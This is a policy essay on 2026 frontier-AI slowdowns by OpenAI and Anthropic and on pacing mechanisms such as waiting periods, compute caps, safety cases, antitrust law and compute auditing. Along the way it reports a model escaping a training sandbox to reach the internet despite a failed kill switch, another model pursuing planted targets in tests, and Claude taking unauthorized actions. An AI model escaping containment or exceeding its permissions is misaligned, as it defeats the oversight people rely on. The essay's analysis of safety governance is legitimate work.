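OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but still held back some smaller experiments. By then it had some evidence that its newer model, Astra, behaved better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It had tested both models on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the attack, with tempting targets placed around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while OpenAI reported that Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that passes a test based on one incident may still fail in a way nobody has thought to test.

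On September 20, about three weeks after the restart and despite the security work in August, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and didn't resume until October 1.

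During this second pause, on September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering training itself. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because companies can't yet make one for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which introduced safety cases and further rules for containing models.

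The November rules cover a model from research through internal deployment to release. OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

The automatic stop may matter more than the 35 seconds, because a fast switch helps little if people need an hour to decide whether to press it. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity.

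Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days. The resulting rules could slow OpenAI for longer, since offline training and constant monitoring make every future run harder. They could also save time if they prevent another escape and halt.

#### Anthropic's change of position

In August, Anthropic seemed less willing to pause than OpenAI. On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said in a report that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

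By September 1, Anthropic had disclosed that it had paused some training too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that product teams had stopped developing new features. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had given security tasks to some researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its usual work. The engineers had started moving in April, according to Fortune (2026), so Anthropic didn't make this change in response to the July attack.

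The larger steps came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Constantin (2026) added in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

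News reports sometimes confused this delay with another step that Amodei announced the same day. Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it has better misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. It has already delayed some launches. Withholding the models protects the public and reduces Anthropic's sales, but it doesn't slow research if employees can still use them.

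For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for every company, so Anthropic's wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposes. He called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

The staff transfers may slow Anthropic more than either wait. Moving product engineers to security delays new features, but research on stronger models can continue. In recent months, however, Anthropic has reassigned dozens of people from the teams that train and run its models to safety and security work indefinitely. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It is hard to say how much this slows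 research, because the remaining staff can give more of the work to AI.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought its model somewhat underestimated the effect. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog, and now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

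It is also unclear whether all six weeks are a real delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use its chips for later stages of training. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone would expose it. Amodei's account implies that Anthropic had planned to start in November, and an embedded evaluator with access to the earlier schedule could confirm this. Amodei said such evaluators were working at the company by the end of November.

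### What did Google, Meta and xAI do?

Much less is known about the other companies. Senior people at Google and Meta signed the July statement, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but the table lists no pauses by their companies. They may have slowed some work without announcing it, since companies often change a schedule for several reasons at once. But after September they had strong reason to publicize a costly delay.

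On November 29, the day before Amodei asked Congress for a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin noted. Google, one of the largest companies, was still presenting faster self-improvement as an achievement two and a half months after two of its main rivals had called for a slowdown. This doesn't show that Google was careless, since Anthropic also uses its models to build better ones.

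Other companies could learn from Meta's disclosure of its own incident, but the disclosure wasn't a promise to slow down. An outside tester's mistake is also easier to fix than a model's behaviour. Musk could have backed his endorsement by offering to hold xAI to the same pace as Anthropic. Without such an offer, Anthropic would have to expect xAI to use any delay to catch up.

### What continued in the same months?

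OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in hacking, on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also had a stronger system that it hadn't released. In August, Altman had told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI was also losing some of the people who worked on these problems. By mid-August, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had left, along with its head of ethics and two people who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, slowing down sometimes helps a company compete for staff, as Anthropic's stories about recruitment also suggest.

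Anthropic continued too. A few weeks before announcing its November delay, it said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its old policy might have required a halt, but the one it adopted in February generally doesn't. The delay was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic chose how long it would last.

Anthropic also went public on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That day, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to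 recursive self-improvement. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

None of this contradicts Amodei's request in September that companies train models more slowly rather than stop. He expected that "progress will still seem fast", and a company could follow his advice and still release a new model every few months. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has slowed down a little or not at all. METR's November estimate that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months gives no sign of a slowdown, though the public models it covers came from earlier work.

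### Why did they slow down?

The executives may be as worried as they say. If so, we would expect them to accept real losses, act before an accident forces them to, and let outsiders check their work. Anthropic's steps in November fit this quite well. Amodei says no incident prompted them, Anthropic is giving up sales by holding models back, and it has moved some of the people who make its models more capable. Letting in embedded evaluators also fits, because it would be risky for a company that planned only to look cautious. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, grants that it sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

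The companies took only small steps, but they may still have been sincere. Even a worried executive will hesitate to slow down much alone if rivals seem likely to keep going.

#### Do they want rules that favour them?

Some critics think the companies' warnings are mainly a way to get laws that favor them. On the day Amodei's September essay came out, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks challenged the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return. If the critics are right, we would expect the companies to talk more than they act, and to ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

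There is some evidence that a slowdown could also benefit Anthropic commercially. Soon after the essay appeared, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China and for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. The first measure could hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and large companies can meet testing requirements more easily than small ones. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since the leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally.

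Other parts of Amodei's proposals don't fit the accusation. His waiting period would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly restrict the leading companies, and those behind could use the time to catch up. He also wants a federal law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own benefit would probably seek protection from both stricter state rules and liability. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei on these two points.

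Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge. It delayed its training run, started its waiting period and let evaluators in without waiting for a law or its rivals. But it still asked for a law, and the law it wants would require much more than it has done alone. Sacks could say that Anthropic should first do at least that much itself. Anthropic could reply that a long wait by one company would mostly help companies that don't wait.

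#### Were they reacting to accidents and politics?

If accidents were the main cause, pauses would start soon after something went wrong, deal with what had failed, and end once it was repaired. OpenAI's behaviour follows this pattern closely. It paused after the Hugging Face attack and again after the September escape, and the November rules on offline training and faster shutdown deal with weaknesses those incidents exposed. This suggests that OpenAI slows down when it finds that it has lost control of something, and not simply because its next model will be more capable. Its leaders may still have been sincere, since people who take a danger seriously would also react to such incidents.

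The pattern fits Anthropic less well. Its engineers began moving in April, and it tied the November delay to a higher standard for the next model. But politics could explain some of the timing. Amodei's first essay came in a week of public alarm. Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that his second came when the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. Even if Anthropic timed the announcement to influence legislators, the delay could still be real.

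#### What did investors think of the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on November 30, after news of the delay. This counts against the argument that investors will punish a company for slowing down. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would hardly affect Anthropic's sales, or that better security would make a costly disaster less likely. They may also have believed, like Palihapitiya, that Amodei's proposals would help the company's market position.

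The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, though. Rumours had spread in the industry over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have bought shares because of them. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If Anthropic already knew this when it delayed its training run, it had a strong new reason to protect its weights, even though the discovery was not itself an incident.

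One morning's share price is also weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay of six months, or to one that let OpenAI overtake Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing is meant to give companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed number of weeks. Anthropic has promised to look again in January. The November delay could become a harder test if Anthropic then finds its security or alignment work unfinished while a rival is releasing a stronger model. It would have to choose between waiting longer and training anyway, and its embedded evaluators would be able to see which it chose and why.

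## How much time does each way of slowing down buy?

The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The group estimates that the waiting period Amodei proposes would gain a few months, and a strict compute cap about a year. There is no comparable estimate for letting development proceed only when reviewers accept a safety case, because that delay could be anything from nothing to many years.

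### Delaying a training run

A company that postpones a training run can still use its researchers and chips to test new algorithms, prepare better data or keep training its existing models. Once the run starts, this work makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic assumes that research continues in this way, and works out to about one day of real delay for every two or three weeks of postponement.

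To gain more time, a company would have to stop its capabilities research as well. The strictest option that Lifland and colleagues list would do this by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Such a halt should delay progress by roughly its own length, minus any time the company makes up afterwards because of the hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that evading a restriction can cause the same catch-up as ending it suddenly.

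Another difficulty, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out, is that nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful. A pause that comes too early stops development before safety work can achieve much, and keeps people from learning when the critical period will begin. If the pause ends before that period, they may have no more time during it than they would have had without the pause, and possibly less. The essay therefore argues for restrictions that a regulator can tighten or loosen.

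Postponing a training run can still be worthwhile if the company uses the time for something it must finish before the model exists. If Anthropic has better protected its weights by January, the delay will have served its purpose, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

### A waiting period

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Research continues during the wait because staff keep using the previous model.

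Suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, and the wait is two months. In those two months, researchers using the old model get through work that would have taken them 2/1.5, or about 1.33, months with the new one. They lose only the remaining 0.67 months. In general, a wait of length W adds

W × (1 − 1/g)

to each generation of models, where g is the speed-up from one model to the next. If the new model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, a two-month wait costs less than six days.

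These losses add up over several generations of models. Suppose the next model would take six months to develop without a waiting period, and each later model would take two thirds as long as the one before.

| Model | Months to develop without a wait | With a two-month wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.7 | 11% |
| 2nd | 4.0 | 4.7 | 17% |
| 4th | 1.8 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 6th | 0.8 | 1.3 | 59% |
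| 8th | 0.35 | 0.79 | 125% |

The formula holds for the first four models. From the fifth on, each model takes less time to develop than the wait lasts, so the company finishes a new model before it is allowed to use the previous one. When the company is developing the eighth model, its researchers are still using the fifth, although the sixth and seventh are finished. The wait then adds less than 0.67 months to each model, but it more than doubles the time the eighth one takes.

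This is when a waiting period matters most. Without one, development times in the example shrink towards zero, and any number of generations of models would fit into 18 months. A two-month waiting period prevents each model from speeding up research until it is two months old, however fast the research has become. This is why Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod".

After eight models, the company in the example is 4.7 months behind where it would have been. A wait of half a month would put it 1.3 months behind, and a wait of six months would put it about 11 months behind. Each extra day of waiting adds less delay as the wait gets longer, because the company can always make some progress with its older models.

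#### What the estimates say

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, as did the Project itself. The model is much more detailed than this example. They measured the delay to different milestones: the full automation of AI research, which is reached once an AI is as good at it as the best human researchers, and superintelligence, which comes later.

| Delay to | 14-day wait | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
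|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock. As in the worked example, the total delay can be longer than a single wait because several generations each add to it, and the shorter wait adds more delay per day of waiting. The AI Futures Project's figures for the longer wait are somewhat generous, because the project assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

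A rough estimate for Anthropic's 14-day wait gives similar results. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days in total. If research continues and each model is 1.5 times as useful as the last, they would add 28 days.

#### How a waiting period can fail

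If the rule covers only models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, a company could get around it by advancing in steps too small to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

Under Wang's proposal, the company would send an auditor a short fingerprint of the exact weights of each checkpoint (a saved version of a model) before using it. This would start a waiting period, initially 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, during which staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The auditor could release a particular checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when it was needed to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

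The company could keep training the model during the wait. Wang decided against blocking the next stage of training because companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because improved algorithms would accumulate until training resumed. Allowing training makes the rule easier for companies to accept, but it also means a company can have a much stronger model ready by the time the wait ends.

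A company could also train an old model on the new one's answers and use the old one for research. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, suggest a version that would prevent this by requiring the AI doing research to be no more capable than the company's models were some months earlier. They also distinguish rules that cover only a company's own staff from rules that cover customers too. Under the first kind, another developer could pay for access to the new model and use it for AI research immediately.

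### A compute cap

A waiting period does little at first. In the worked example, it slows development of the first model by only 11%. A compute cap takes effect at once because it reduces the number of chips researchers can use for experiments and training, whichever model is helping them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a company might shift computing power away from capabilities work. The company would log everything that runs on its chips, sort it into capabilities work and other work, and publish the totals after an auditor had checked them. In the paper's example, a company that now uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities cuts this to 20%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

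They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI improves itself very quickly) by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place, such as an international agreement.

#### Why a tenfold cut doesn't mean a tenfold slowdown

Cutting computing power slows AI progress by less than the size of the cut. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post that uses the AI Futures model, estimates that a tenfold cut would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Progress is ten times slower at first because training has a tenth of the chips. It then partly recovers because researchers keep finding better algorithms, though more slowly than before.

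For a cut by a factor of c, the slowdown N works out as

N = (r × c^b)^(1/(1 + b))

where r is the factor by which research effort falls, and b is how quickly further improvements to the software get harder to find. Suppose c is 10, research effort falls by the square root of that, about 3.2, and b is 1. Progress is then about 5.6 times slower. If improvements never got harder to find, b would be 0 and the slowdown would be just 3.2. If they got harder very quickly, it would approach ten, because a company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability and would hardly be able to find any.

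If the median estimate of six is right and the same formula holds for smaller cuts, going from 66% to 15% would slow progress about threefold. But the cap is a percentage, and companies keep buying chips. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, then after about 13 months 15% of it will equal what the company used for research before the cap. The company would still be behind where it would have been without the cap, but its research would be speeding up again. One alternative is a fixed limit, such as 10% of the computing power the company was using at the end of 2026.

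#### Is it the chips or the AI?

How well a cap works compared with a waiting period depends on what is speeding up research. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers who get more done with AI need more chips to test their ideas, so their company will buy more, and these extra chips account for part of the speed-up.

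Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. With the same labour, a tenfold cut in compute would slow software progress to about 35% of its former speed. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours limits on computing power. This seems right, but the company may have bought many of its chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, in which case a waiting period would remove some of the reason to buy them.

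#### How a cap can fail

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A company under pressure would have a strong incentive to classify capabilities experiments as safety research. The full version of their proposal lists this among the most worrying ways to cheat, along with using computing power outside the company. Executives might also misreport the totals, so the cap depends on outside auditors.

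A cap could also change what researchers work on. A company with plenty of AI labour but few chips for experiments would look for research that needs less computing power. If it found enough such research, the cap would gain less than a year.

The essay on how to slow down AI proposes three measures that would reinforce each other: a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for research, a tax that rises as the company nears that cap, and a separate limit on single training runs, which would make evasion harder. The tax would slow companies down before they reached the cap, which may help with gradual harms, such as disruption that society needs time to adapt to.

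Lifland and Dean consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. In the worked example, the delays from the two would roughly add up, because the wait would still add 0.67 months to each generation even if a cap made every generation take three times as long. The cap would also postpone the point at which generations become shorter than the wait.

### How reliable are the estimates?

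Nearly all these figures rest on one family of models. Gould and Bostock's results agree with the AI Futures Project's largely because they used the Project's model, so they aren't independent confirmation. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) explains how an earlier version of it works. The model has three stages:

- AI takes over all of a company's coding. The date comes from extending METR's time horizons to a level at which, by the group's guess, AI could replace the company's programmers. The model adjusts the trend for the growth of computing power and for AI's own help with research.
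- AI becomes as good as the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the group calls research taste.
- AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Whether this speeds up or fizzles out depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Throughout the model, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits how much extra AI labour can achieve. The group estimated the strength of this limit partly by asking AI researchers. Some of the model's other numbers come from data, but many are what the group calls "intuitive guesses". The model leaves out some things that could matter, such as AI's help with designing and making chips, and possible shortages of training data.

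The estimates of delay depend most on the last two stages, which are the least certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, called its model the best of its kind, but he trusted its forecast of how fast AI would improve itself less than its forecast of when coding would be automated. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. A four-month delay would be large relative to a six-month transition but small relative to a five-year one.

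The group's forecasting history is another reason for caution. When it rebuilt the model in 2025, its forecast for fully automated coding moved back by three to five years, mostly because it had changed how it modelled AI research rather than because of new evidence. Another such change could easily double or halve the estimates of delay.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different kind of model, in which algorithms improve through experiments that need computing power and there is no runaway self-improvement. If computing power grows half as fast, so do time horizons, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2. A waiting period would achieve nothing in this model, because AI doesn't do any of the research. A cap would still cause a delay: a company that needed 13 months to get back to its old research budget would eventually end up about 13 months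 behind, close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. This makes me somewhat more confident in the estimate for a cap than in those for a waiting period.

#### Do they add up to "a year or two"?

In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If a 60-day wait gains about four months, it would provide a third of one year or a sixth of two. If longer waits also gain less per day, gaining a full year would require a wait of about six months or more. Lifland and colleagues suggested a nine-month wait.

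Besides the waiting period, Amodei's November proposals include risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. All of these could cause delays, and he didn't say that the waiting period alone would provide the full year or two. But he isn't relying on a compute cap, the only measure here with an estimate close to a year. According to Lifland, he puts more hope in blocking models that reach certain capability levels before safety and security have caught up. Most of his extra year would therefore have to come from people deciding that a particular model isn't safe enough yet.

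### Should a safety case decide the delay?

Under this approach, a company has to convince outside reviewers that its next step is safe. If they accept the argument, it can go ahead at once; otherwise it has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. The delay therefore lasts as long as the safety work takes, at least if the reviewers judge well.

Supporters of basing the slowdown on risk prefer it because the other mechanisms slow down safe and dangerous models alike. A 60-day wait, for example, would delay a harmless model longer than necessary but still be too short for one that would try to take over. Leicht describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slower when progress would overwhelm institutions, which requires a judgment about risk. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, also prefers blocking the internal use of models to capping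 compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment.

Lifland and colleagues made the strongest case for a limit on risk in August. Their best guess at the ideal system was such a limit, enforced by independent assessors. Companies would have a reason to choose safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, because these would lower their measured risk. They could also advance when it was safe and use the more capable models for safety research. The group's example was a limit of 1% existential risk a month, which would allow a total risk of about 11% over a year.

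By November, the same group had published an argument against using the approach now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company that stops only when it has a dangerous model may also have its methods stolen by someone who won't stop. And there may be too little time left to reach an agreement with other countries, which are more likely to believe a company that is already slowing down than one that promises to stop later.

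These objections are strongest if reviewers consider only whether a model is safe to deploy. They are weaker if the company has to make its case before training and reviewers can reject that case for poor security alone. Amodei's risk assessments would cover security and would apply whenever a company started training a new frontier model or using it internally. This would slow companies down earlier, though reviewers would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

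Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on their own judgment of long and complicated arguments, while companies with billions of dollars at stake pressed them to approve. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval. Reviewers could also favour some companies over others, or they might be too strict and hold companies back for so long that a hostile country got ahead.

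OpenAI cleared Astra for release quickly, which supports the worry about leniency. Independent reviewers might have taken longer, but they would have had no better method for deciding.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to measure risk from the ability to hold back when safety requires it. A safety case needs both, while a compute cap or a fixed wait needs only the ability to hold back. Because the ability to measure risk is still weak, there is good reason to start with fixed rules, as Westover suggests. These could include a six-month wait, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a strict limit on computing power. Lifland and colleagues also put the limit on risk last in their sequence because it needs the most preparation.

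Fixed rules rely on judgment too, but people make that judgment when they choose the number of days or the size of the cap, before any particular model is waiting for approval. They can get the number badly wrong, but it is much easier to check whether a company has waited 60 days than whether its model has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

A law could also combine the two by setting a fixed minimum wait and requiring an approved safety case to end it. Every company would then wait at least 60 days, even if reviewers accepted a weak case. Any longer wait would still depend on how willing reviewers were to reject a safety case.

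## Can rivals agree to slow down together?

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all said that AI should advance more slowly, but this is still far from an agreement. Before a company gives up months of research, it will want to know that a joint slowdown is legal, that it can tell whether the others are complying, and that any company that cheats will be penalized. In the two-company game, inspections alone can be enough when both companies fear a disaster. If one would still rather race, a penalty is also necessary.

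### Is a joint slowdown legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts are strictest with competitors who agree to fix prices or limit output, and generally don't ask whether they had a good reason. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that none of them would release a stronger model before June. Their customers would keep paying the same subscriptions for older models, and none of the three would risk losing them to a better model from the other two. A judge might treat this as an agreement to limit output, much like oil companies agreeing to pump less.

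Safety isn't much of a defence in antitrust cases. An American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act doesn't let companies decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Regulators have also punished rivals for holding back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, an AI slowdown would aim to make products safer, but it would still be a promise between competitors not to improve as fast as they could.

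On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI). They allege an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, and want triple damages and a court order blocking the agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as the companies' paying subscribers. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei proposed a slowdown and Altman agreed. A few days later, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns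 are fake.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed on speed, since it is legal to share a rival's goals or copy its actions. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused different things at different times, and nothing public suggests that either waited for the other, which helps the companies' defense. But a lawsuit like this can discourage executives from discussing speed at all, long before a court decides whether they did anything wrong.

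#### The waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety. He thought it would help if governments mediated the talks, but they would only have to permit them. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a law. The plaintiffs use both statements to argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one showed intent.

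AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much larger than Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning that the companies want to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

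The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would let the leading companies decide how fast their own market moves. But the two requests are compatible, since a company could want a law, expect Congress to take years to pass it, and want to talk to its rivals in the meantime.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of the useful safety work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, competitors can already lobby the government together and ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked whether antitrust law can already tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether a joint slowdown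 needs special protection. The existing options best suit shared tests and security standards. Pacing requires promises to cap research or hold back models, which are the riskiest kind of cooperation.

A US waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down*, points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. The Commission has since written informal protection for standards agreed between competitors, but only for sustainability standards.

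If a law set the pace for everyone, most of this difficulty would disappear, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. A law can also punish a company that goes too fast, while a waiver only makes it legal for companies to promise each other they'll slow down.

### How could companies check on each other?

#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's embedded evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. They could check things that outsiders usually have to take the company's word for, such as whether a training run started early or whether researchers used a new model during its waiting period.

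Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest banks all year. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that the threat of huge fines makes their work effective. Karpf thinks Amodei's version is closer to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

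Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Salaries that high for evaluators would probably come from the company's backers, while evaluators earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

The source of the money may matter less than Karpf suggests. Banks also pay for their own supervision, through fees to the OCC, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes a report. Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, who have the access of bank supervisors but not their legal power.

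Even legal power isn't always enough. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's regulator, the OCC, admitted in 2017 that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and hadn't followed them up properly. AI evaluators could have a harder job. Leicht expects that if AI systems start building their successors very quickly, even people inside the company will struggle to tell whether the work is safe. Checking whether a particular job ran on a particular day should be easier, if the company keeps good records.

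#### Accounting for every chip

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* describes what those records might look like. Larsen and Dean call the four-step method verified compute allocation disclosure.

1. The company logs everything that runs on its chips, including how long it ran, who started it, and which code, data or model it used. If an AI agent starts another job, the log links the two.
2. The company converts the time on its different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates how many chips were idle.
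3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

Here is their example for a company that isn't pacing.

| Use of computing power | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
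| Other customer use | 19% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% |
| Monitors that look for misuse | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

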